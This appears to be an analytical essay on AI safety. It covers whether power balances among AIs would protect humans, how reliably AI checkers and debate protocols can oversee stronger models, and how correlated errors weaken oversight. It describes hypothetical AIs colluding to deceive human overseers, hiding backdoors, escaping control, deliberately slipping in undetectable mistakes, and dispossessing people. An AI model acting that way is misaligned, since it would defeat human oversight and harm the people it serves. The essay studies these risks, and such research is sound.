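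But AIs that expected the robbery to stop with humans might face almost no risk. Filan (2026) raises this objection when interviewing Assadi in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, suggesting that AIs could rob only those who produce nothing. Assadi replies by imagining three types of AI, A, B and C, in ascending order of ability. Type A may be useful today, but it will one day be obsolete while still owning property, which is the position people are in now. It should therefore oppose a rule that the useless can be robbed.

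The reply works only if AI progress continues and new AIs replace old ones. If developers can keep upgrading the same AIs, those AIs might never become useless. Assadi answers that people might be upgraded too, but Filan is probably right that AIs would be easier to upgrade, since their designers can plan for it. And when progress eventually slows, the most capable AIs will no longer expect anything to overtake them. They would then spare people only if they still needed the work of weaker AIs that would refuse to cooperate with thieves.

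The historical evidence is mixed. Assadi cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops, and says in the interview that industrial output fell by 80%. However, Russia was fighting a civil war after years of world war, and the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. Taking property from people who produced nothing would do much less direct damage, so only the precedent could deter AIs from doing it.

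The expulsion of the Cherokees is closer to the situation people would face. Under Andrew Jackson, the United States took the land of tribes it had treaties with. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes then distrusted American offers and the wars with them became more costly. But those tribes could make the wars more costly only because they could still fight. American settlers don't seem to have concluded that the government might take their farms too.

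Grace thinks a clear dividing line between humans and AIs is dangerous because robbing an easily identified minority looks like a special case and sets less of a precedent. Each plotter can also guess which side the others will probably take, so they need less secret planning. Grace hopes that a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures would blur the line, and she opposes separate laws for humans and AIs. Biology might keep the line clear anyway, since a disease could kill every human without threatening any AI.

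Even AIs that obeyed the letter of the law could leave people with nothing. *On Owning Galaxies* points out that a much smarter AI could find a way to get people to sign their property away. McCluskey gives the example of waste heat, which every AI gives off. A large enough population of AIs could make Earth too hot for people without stealing anything. The AIs would need a rule against this only if they cared about people or had to answer to them.

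### A second attempt after a failure

If the first superintelligence takes control of everything, its developers have to get its goals right the first time. But a population of many AIs might survive having some dangerous members, as societies survive having some criminals, as long as the other AIs could contain them. Developers could then study what went wrong and build something better. They have improved language models through this kind of trial and error, and it is hard to believe that researchers in 2015 could have worked out the methods in advance.

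Containment has to be very reliable for this to help much. Suppose that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned, and that the first aligned one ends the danger. If the other AIs have a 50% chance of containing each failure, the chance of reaching an aligned AI before a disaster is only 18%. It rises to 53% if they have a 90% chance of containing each failure, and to 92% if they have a 99% chance. Learning from failures also helps. If the chance of alignment starts at 10% and rises by ten percentage points with every attempt, a 90% chance of containing each failure gives a 77% chance of success.

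How often the other AIs succeed in containing a rogue one depends partly on their combined strength, as in Hobbes's account of the weak joining forces against the strong. It also depends on how quickly the rogue AI can do damage. A coalition that could defeat it in a month would be too late if it could release a deadly disease in a day. And if all the AIs had the same hidden flaw, there might be none left to contain the rogue ones.

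The AIs' motives matter too. Misaligned AIs (those with goals their developers did not intend) would have good reason to stop a rival from conquering them, but they might not object if the rival harmed only people. People would also need to notice the failure and keep control of what came next. If the AIs designed their own successors, there would be further attempts, but nobody would be trying to make them go well for humanity.

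### Would AIs side with each other against people?

Yudkowsky (2022) argues that a balance among superintelligences would not include people. In item 34 of *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he imagines twenty superintelligences with different goals and predicts that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that people could not take part in the agreements, partly because they can't reliably reason about a superintelligence's code.

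If two AIs could read and understand each other's programs, they could cooperate without relying on trust. Each could adopt the rule "cooperate with any agent whose program shows that it will cooperate with me" and check that the other had adopted it too. A person can't check an AI's program in this way and has no readable program to offer in return.

Item 35 extends the argument to plans for playing AIs off against each other. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and designs microscopic machinery for people. Another secretly wants paperclips, and people ask it to check the design. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that let a dangerous design through. If the checker could verify this commitment, both AIs would gain by deceiving the people, even though they want different things and may never have discussed it.

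Assadi doubts that AIs could cooperate so perfectly. Neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so sharing their code might prove little. Even fully rational agents fail to reach agreements when they have secrets to protect or can't bind their future selves. AIs might build another AI together to enforce a treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in it. McCluskey adds that an AI might lie about which code it is running. He expects that AIs will need some time after reaching roughly human-level intelligence before they can cooperate this closely, but says it is unclear what people would gain from that time.

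These are good reasons to doubt that twenty AIs would act as a single agent. But AIs could exclude people without any unusual ability to read each other's code, as long as they could bargain with each other more easily than with people. Even rival colonial powers sometimes settled their disputes at the expense of the people whose land they wanted.

Suppose two rival AIs each own 45% of everything and people own the other 10%. People offer one of the AIs a fifth of their property to turn against its rival. The AIs talk to each other constantly, so the rival soon learns of the offer and makes a better one, to split everything the people own, which would leave each AI with 50%. If the first AI fought its rival instead, and the war destroyed 20% of all resources, it would need more than a 62.5% chance of winning to do better on average, even if it kept everything that was left. If the two AIs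 were evenly matched, people's help would have to raise its chance of winning from 50% to above 62.5%, and the AI would also have to leave them something afterwards.

Colonial powers also fought each other, and indigenous peoples, who could offer fighters and knowledge of the country, often allied with one against another. The comment on *Linkpost Robin Hanson Why Not Wait On AI Risk* predicts that people would become more of a liability than an asset to any AI faction as AIs grew stronger. Factions might seek human support for a while with highly persuasive false promises, then dispose of their human supporters once the factions had settled their conflict.

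A more hopeful reply starts from the AIs' goals. Misaligned AIs with unrelated goals have reason to fear each other as well as people. Partly aligned AIs all care about human interests to some degree, so they could form an alliance based on those interests. The misaligned AIs might form an alliance in response, but they would have little in common except their enemies and could expect to fight each other if they won. Similarly, the democracies in the Second World War had a shared cause, while Germany and Japan were mainly allies of convenience.

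An alliance of partly aligned AIs is a more plausible route to safety than a few perfectly aligned advocates, since many more AIs might be partly aligned. But the alliance would have to be strong enough to hold off its opponents. Its members would also need to share a concern for people without sharing the same blind spots, and training them in similar ways might produce both the shared concern and the shared blind spots. Their opponents wouldn't need a common cause to work together. The democracies and the Soviet Union won the Second World War in an alliance of convenience. Misaligned AIs could similarly agree to divide resources according to their power, and each might prefer its share to the risks of a war.

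### Do people need power of their own?

All these hopes fail if one AI dominates the rest, apart from the original 10% chance that it happens to be aligned. They differ in what else they require:

| Source of protection | Balance needed among AIs | Independence needed | Power people need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned advocates | Advocates strong enough to protect people from the rest | Alignment doesn't depend on a single recipe | None |
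| Coalitions that people join | Rival groups so evenly matched that people can tip the balance | The groups don't make a deal at people's expense | Enough to be worth having as allies |
| Shared law | Many powerful AIs, with no small group stronger than the rest | AIs can't easily conspire, and fear being next | None, once the law includes them |
| Repeated attempts | Other AIs can stop a dangerous one in time | The others don't have the same flaw | Control over what replaces it |

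Shared law is the most attractive of these for people who have lost all their power, but it protects them only if someone includes them in it. *On Owning Galaxies* accepts that AIs might respect each other's property, as countries respect international law because doing so is often better for them than war. But it argues that there is no reason to expect AIs to extend this to people, who would not be parties to the agreement. Assadi replies that AIs will enter the economy gradually, while they still have to work with people, and will inherit a property system that already includes people.

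That is plausible if AIs develop slowly and in great variety, but less reassuring about what happens later. AIs that found the inherited law useful could get rid of human owners without abolishing it, by keeping all the rules that protected AIs and removing the ones that protected people. The main thing stopping them would be their fear of what that might lead to.

McCluskey compares humans' prospects to those of the Amish, a religious community that limits its size and organisation while living among much larger institutions. The Amish are thriving in North America but could not sustain their culture in Europe. He concludes that checks and balances between AIs would leave humans in a precarious position at best.

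## Can AI systems reliably check other AI systems?

AIs that pursue their own interests may have little reason to protect people, but developers can also use AIs as tools to review, grade or audit the work of other AIs. The case for relying on these checks assumes that checking work is easier than doing it, so a checker can keep up with a somewhat more capable system. It also assumes that several checkers will rarely miss the same fault, so developers can make the risk very small by adding more checkers.

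In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike gives a reason for optimism: checking work is easier than producing it. He thinks this applies to alignment research as well as to many other fields. Factoring is a standard example. A computer can check the prime factors of a large number by multiplying them in an instant, but may need an impractically long time to find them.

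Some companies already use AI checkers every day. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that reviews every proposed code change at OpenAI and more than 100,000 external changes a day. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding system, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. The reviewer could find a large share of known serious faults with a small fraction of the computing power that Codex used to write the code. But when the researchers reduced the reviewer's computing power, its performance fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code. The reviewer and Codex also use the same underlying model, so they are equally capable but hardly independent.

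### Drexler's plan for preventing collusion

A checker must also be willing to report what it finds. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get trustworthy answers from superintelligent systems without trusting any one of them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* adapts this argument and describes how the work might be divided. Some systems would compete to propose plans and others to find problems with them. People would choose a plan, specialised systems would carry out its parts, and others would monitor the results.

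Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and understand their shared situation. Drexler proposes that developers reverse each of these conditions. They would use many systems with different training and opposed objectives, restrict which of them could communicate, and tell each one only what its task required. They would also use fixed models that keep no memory of earlier problems, so that no system could reward or punish another for past behavior, and arrange the work so that a single honest critic could expose the rest. Drexler notes that developers already have ordinary reasons to do most of this, since a varied group of critics finds more mistakes.

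Suppose that ten critics all notice a dangerous fault, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, there is an 89% chance that at least one reports it, and with twenty critics the chance is 99%. If they all reason the same way and reach the same decision, the chance is 20% however many critics there are.

Yudkowsky expects something closer to the second case, as he does for the twenty superintelligences in *AGI Ruin*. In his reply to Drexler, he called it arrogant to think we could stop systems much smarter than us from cooperating when they would all gain from it. Each system could simply estimate how the others were likely to reason, and cooperate if enough seemed likely to do the same. This would require no messages or memory, so Drexler's restrictions might not prevent it.

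Drexler answered that people should not dismiss a promising approach without something like a theorem, and that a general appeal to the systems' intelligence is far from one. He also thinks Yudkowsky wrongly assumes that a highly capable system must be an agent with lasting goals. A system might design machines or find flaws at a superhuman level without having goals beyond its current task, and it would then have nothing to gain from colluding.

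Yudkowsky accepts that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate with each other, but asks what people could do with them before someone built stronger ones. Drexler would use them to design and test physical defences that could withstand the stronger systems. His plan therefore needs to prevent collusion only until those defences are ready. Yudkowsky sees a further danger in this plan, because AIs that detect each other's deceptions have to become good at thinking about deception.

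Making two systems true opponents is also difficult. Developers might give a critic one point for every fault it reports and the proposer one point for every fault that goes unreported, which would make their interests opposite as far as points were concerned. But if the systems had other goals, and escaping human control would give each an even chance of achieving its own, both might prefer to take that chance. They would refuse to cooperate only if each minded the other's success as much as it valued its own. Yudkowsky doubts that developers can shape a system's goals anywhere near precisely enough to guarantee this.

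One defector is enough to break up a conspiracy among AI systems only if people can verify what it tells them. If one critic reports a fault and nine others disagree, people need a way to tell who is right. A critic can demonstrate a fault in computer code by supplying a test that makes the program fail. But if the dispute is about a plan whose effects will take years to appear, people might have to choose between experts whose reasoning they can't follow.

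### How far behind can a checker be?

Even an honest checker may not be capable enough. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability matters with four games in which one AI tries to thwart another's oversight. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for how well it played each side. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a player 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven. They compared these ratings with the models' general capability, which they measured by scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers.

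From the fitted trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead in general capability:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify and vote out a player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two opposing debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
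| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, random play almost never wins.

In Mafia and Wargames, the overseers' ratings rose faster with general capability than the ratings of the systems trying to evade oversight. The reverse was true in Backdoor Code, mainly because stronger models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect than those from weaker ones.

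Developers might try to avoid a large gap by working in stages, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The figures in the table already assume the best number of stages for each game. Under the rating formula, adding stages can help but often doesn't. Suppose a game favours overseers by 400 points, and skill at the game rises in step with general capability. An overseer would then have a 50% chance of success against a system 400 points more capable. With one intermediate system, each of the two checks would have a 76% chance of success, so both would succeed 58% of the time. With three checks the chance falls to 56%, because every extra stage is another chance to fail. If the game favours neither side, going from one check to two lowers the overall chance of success from 9% to 6%.

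High reliability is essential when developers must succeed repeatedly. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which a single failure among many attempts would cause a permanent loss of control. If each attempt had a 99% chance of success, the chance of avoiding failure would drop to one half after about 69 attempts.

The exact percentages are a weak guide to real oversight. The researchers told the models to misbehave, the programs were short, and an AI that describes an escape in a story might not be able to carry one out. The models, such as GPT-4o, are also far behind today's best. But the differences between the games suggest that developers can't judge a checker from the size of the capability gap alone. They also need to know which side gains more from extra capability at the given task.

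*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary mistakes, with no attempt to deceive. Fifteen models solved problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then judged the solutions. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from a weak model but only 17% of those from a much stronger one. The weak model's mistakes were often obvious, such as self-contradictions. Stronger models tended to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so the whole solution looked sound.

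This result also weakens the premise that checking is easier than doing. The checkers often solved a problem themselves and compared answers, so they rejected correct solutions when their own were wrong. On hard mathematical problems, better problem-solvers soon stopped being better checkers, and their accuracy levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. A proposed pair of prime factors is easy to check by multiplying them, but many important questions, such as whether a plan has dangerous side effects, have no such simple test.

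Stronger models make fewer unintentional mistakes, so their work may be more reliable overall even if a checker catches a smaller share of them. This reasoning does not apply to deliberate mistakes, because a capable system could introduce as many as it predicted would go undetected.

### Several checkers with the same blind spot

Adding checkers works extremely well if they fail independently. If five such checkers each miss 10% of faults, only one fault in 100,000 gets past all of them (0.1⁵). But suppose half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share. All five then miss the 5% of faults in the blind spot and almost none of the others, so about one fault in 20 gets past them, which is 5,000 times as many as if they failed independently.

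*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families made many of the same mistakes when judging whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single judge 71.8%, while nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

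Kohli estimates how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to with the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The test treated the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer. Those people often disagreed, so some of the judges' "errors" may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But Kohli found much the same when judges chose the better of two responses.

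Correlations between pairs of checkers may still not show how often all the checkers miss the same fault. Suppose there are three checkers and four equally common kinds of fault. In one case, all three miss the first kind, and a different checker misses each of the others. In a second case, all three catch the first kind, and a different pair misses each of the others. In both cases, every checker misses half of all faults and every pair misses a quarter together, as if the checkers were independent. But all three together miss a quarter of faults in the first case and none in the second.

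*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) gives evidence that real models are more like the first case. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on mathematical problems, and all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate rests on just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. The test also measured whether models could solve problems, not whether they could check solutions, and some might have been able to recognise a bad solution even if they couldn't improve on it.

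Reliability also depends on how developers combine the checkers' verdicts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model, yet at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote overrules a lone correct objection, so it is a poor rule for catching rare dangers.

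Developers could instead investigate whenever any checker objects, but they would get many more false alarms. If five checkers each independently objected to 5% of sound work, developers would have to investigate 23% of it. Trębacz and colleagues let OpenAI's reviewer miss some faults so that it would raise fewer false alarms, because engineers ignore a tool that wastes their time.

### Stronger checkers or different ones?

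Using models from different companies makes checkers more independent, but by less than one might hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that they often made the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

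Shared errors also distort the grades models give each other. A judge model that would give a wrong answer itself will mark the same answer from another model as correct and the right answer as wrong. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially ones from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same bias towards models that merely make similar mistakes to the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, similarity still predicted higher marks after the researchers accounted for accuracy. Among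 the 130 models they compared, the more capable models' mistakes were more alike.

AI systems may share errors more often than people do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier research, and because an event that surprises everyone will make any group of forecasters wrong together.

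These findings suggest that parity and independence pull against each other. A checker has to be highly capable to notice a strong model's faults, but highly capable models tend to have the same faults, and only a few companies make them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that covers both problems. If two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they will both accept a share equal to

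p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term depends only on how accurate the models are. The second measures how much shared errors add. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using a simple classifier to read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models came from different families.

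The formula can also show what would happen if one company's AI pulled ahead. Suppose that this AI gets 5% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and that a second copy, asked separately, would repeat 80% of those errors. The company could use the copy as a checker, or it could use a weaker model from elsewhere whose errors have a correlation of 0.25 with those of the leading AI:

| Checker | Checker's error rate | Both wrong, so nobody notices | Checker objects to a right answer |
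|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the leading AI | 5% | 4.0% | 1% |
| Outside model, slightly weaker | 10% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Outside model, weaker | 20% | 3.2% | 17% |
| Outside model, much weaker | 40% | 4.7% | 35% |

An outside model leaves fewer errors unnoticed than a copy of the model being checked, until the outside model's own error rate reaches about 30%. But its false alarms become a problem at a much lower error rate, because someone has to decide which model is right each time they disagree. At an error rate of 20%, the outside model would be wrong in about nine out of ten disagreements, and people might reasonably start to ignore it. A copy would be no use against a hidden goal, since it would have the same goal.

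An evaluator can find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error. This method exposed between 5% and 78% of shared errors, depending on the test. It can't expose models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, as a well-informed liar would.

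### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A group of AIs can also fail because each one leaves the checking to others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single AI agents with teams of nine, a manager and eight programmers, on the same tasks. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model from Anthropic, and none had a reason to work against the others.

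In one task, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide whether to put safety or cost first. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal, at $4,000 each. Sending the other 73 home cost $500 each, so even perfect choices would have cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

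Teams put safety first much less often than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models, but only 1 and 5 points for the other two. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer therefore couldn't predict how a team would behave from how capable or safe its members were individually.

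Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to assume that a problem is someone else's job. Each programmer worked on one part, so teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and discover that it was missing patients. When an agent did notice, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to someone else. On the sepsis task, the average gap across models fell from 24 points to 4 once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it.

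That is good evidence for the sepsis task, but in news recommendations the same behaviour consistently explained the gap for only one model. Another Claude model also read the transcripts and classified what the agents had done. It had access to each run's outcome, which might have biased its classifications, although it had to support every finding with a quotation.

Surprisingly, ordinary review didn't reliably help. The researchers tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everyone. They also told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements consistently brought teams back to the level of a single agent, and neither did making every programmer responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with the more capable models.

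The best remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements. The safety lead tested the whole system and fixed its problems, while the document seems to have made all the programmers more cautious. The two measures together worked in almost every case, and a similar combination worked for teams writing business proposals.

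Drexler's plan gives AIs specialised roles and limited communication, which makes it harder for them to conspire but also harder for any of them to see a danger that arises only when the parts are combined. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves with a simple example that two components can each be safe alone but unsafe in combination. A safety lead solves this problem because it can see everything and change anything, but a misaligned AI would need the same access to sabotage the whole project. Developers could reduce the risk by letting the lead inspect and test everything but requiring a person to approve its changes. That would work only while people understood the changes well enough to judge them.

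## Does AI debate need evenly matched debaters?

Debate is a proposal for helping a person or a weaker AI judge work that they could not check alone. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei suggest training two AIs by having them argue against each other in front of a judge.

### How a debate works

Both debaters see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most useful true information. The game is zero-sum, so one debater gains whatever the other loses. Developers use the verdicts to train the debaters, and the trained AI can later answer questions without a debate.

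In one example, two AIs called Alice and Bob advise someone on a holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater attacks the other's weakest point instead of listing everything in favour of each place, so the traveller has to judge only the last thing they disagree about.

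The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies will usually lose, and training will favour honest answers. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true for a particular kind of question and judge.

In principle, a short debate can settle a question that is far too big for the judge to answer alone. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The answer is six, but Alice says seven. She has to break her total down, so she claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob says the second figure is false. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the second figure again. She claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16, and Bob challenges the claim about 15 and 16. Alice has to name a number, so she says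 that 15 is prime. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. The judge has done three small sums and checked one number. For the primes up to a trillion, the debate would need about 40 halvings instead of four.

Irving and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the judge can do only polynomial-time calculations, in which the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. Such a judge can answer simple questions alone and can check a proof that someone else supplies. With a debate, the judge can decide questions of the form

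∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

which means that Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further statement, and so on until the judge H accepts her answer to the question q. If the debate can be long enough, this covers every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves is one example. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can count the score after two champions have played the game out.

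The theorem assumes optimal play, which no real AI can achieve on hard problems, and a judge who never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy. They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, it was right 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false answer at the start, and 74.4% of the time if the liar could change its answer.

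### Parity without rivals

Bob's skill matters a great deal in the debate about primes. If Alice hides her error in one half of the range at each step, Bob has to pick the correct half every time. Over 40 steps, he would catch her only 13% of the time if he had a 95% chance of being right at each step, but 96% of the time if he had a 99.9% chance. Irving and colleagues say that the debaters must be "approximately matched in strength", because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute.

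Strictly speaking, only the honest debater has to be strong. Debate still works if an honest Bob is far more capable than a lying Alice. But developers don't know in advance which of the two will lie, so the safe choice is to make them equally capable, which they can do by using the same model for both.

This kind of parity doesn't depend on how power is distributed in the world. A company with no rivals, whose AI was far ahead of every other, could still have two copies of that AI debate each other, so the argument for debate doesn't require more than one AI developer. The argument would fail if the two copies worked together, because neither would then expose the other. It would also fail if the judge were so much less capable than the copies that it couldn't tell a good argument from a bad one. The figures in the last section suggest that oversight by debate becomes less reliable as that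 gap in capability grows.

Two copies of a model can still be unequal if the rules favour one role. The last speaker may have an advantage because nobody can reply. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters could speak simultaneously or swap places for a second debate, or that the judge could give one side a head start, as the second player gets in Go.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

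Bob can also lose to Alice when she is an exact copy of him. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test which shows that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors, and finding them could take longer than either debater has. Alice divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these ten claims is false, but he can only guess which. If he guesses correctly, Alice divides that range into ten more, and the chance that he guesses correctly three times in a row is one in a thousand.

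In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard ones, so that an honest opponent knows there is a flaw somewhere but can't find it with reasonable effort. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. The problem arose naturally in earlier debate experiments.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a form of debate that doesn't need evenly matched debaters. The debater arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even if it can use only efficient strategies, and a dishonest opponent gains nothing from vastly more computing power. However, the debaters must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. For a large computer program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

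In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid that problem by changing Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that smaller claim until it reaches something a person can judge. Alice gains if she is right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more if the error is large.

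In the factors example, Bob can say that each of the ten claims is 90% likely to be true and that exactly one is false. If Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she can't profit from a flaw she can't find. Bob's opening estimate that the number is not prime also denies her the reward she would have received if he had agreed with her. But if Alice is honest and knows that a particular claim is true, she can profit whenever Bob doubts it.

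Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can avoid losing on average with computing power "comparable" to the prover's. This is still a form of parity, and the estimator may need more computing power than the prover. Their bound on the estimator's computing power includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of smaller claims at each step. The factor is 64 for two claims but about a billion for ten, so Alice would have to split her argument into only a few parts at a time to keep it small.

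An honest prover can win only if some AI of the kind in training can answer every smaller claim correctly. The argument must also be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the answer, so ρ is 4. But if an argument has 100 steps and fails if any one is false, ρ is 100.

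An honest prover with an unstable argument may lose, although a dishonest one still can't expect to win. This failure is safe, but it could make the method useless for long chains of reasoning, including many mathematical proofs, unless the prover found a more robust way to argue. The guaranteed reward for honesty is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels, so it also shrinks quickly with depth. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, it is only 1/4,096 on a scale where the final round is worth up to 1. The main theorem was originally wrong because of how it defined stability. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error and corrected it in 2026.

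The first attempt to train AIs in this way failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used small Llama models, with one to eight billion parameters, to answer questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the provers' average rewards stayed near or below zero. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way language models learn. But their provers often produced smaller claims that had little to do with the original one, so the models may have been too weak. The debates were also too shallow to test whether the method defeats obfuscated arguments.

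### Does debate help the judge?

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer that may be wrong. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had debaters argue about a story when the judge could read only the passages they quoted. Debate helped weaker judges, and it helped more when the debaters were more persuasive. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on the same kind of task. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this research, Julian Michael says that judges became more accurate as the debaters grew stronger, and that debate was the only method tested for which this was clearly true. These results concern matched debaters who improve together, so they don't show what happens when one becomes stronger than the other.

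The judges in those experiments lacked information that a debater could supply with a quotation. A judge who has all the information but can't reason as well as the debaters is harder to help. Also in 2024, Kenton and colleagues tested weak judges on mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone.

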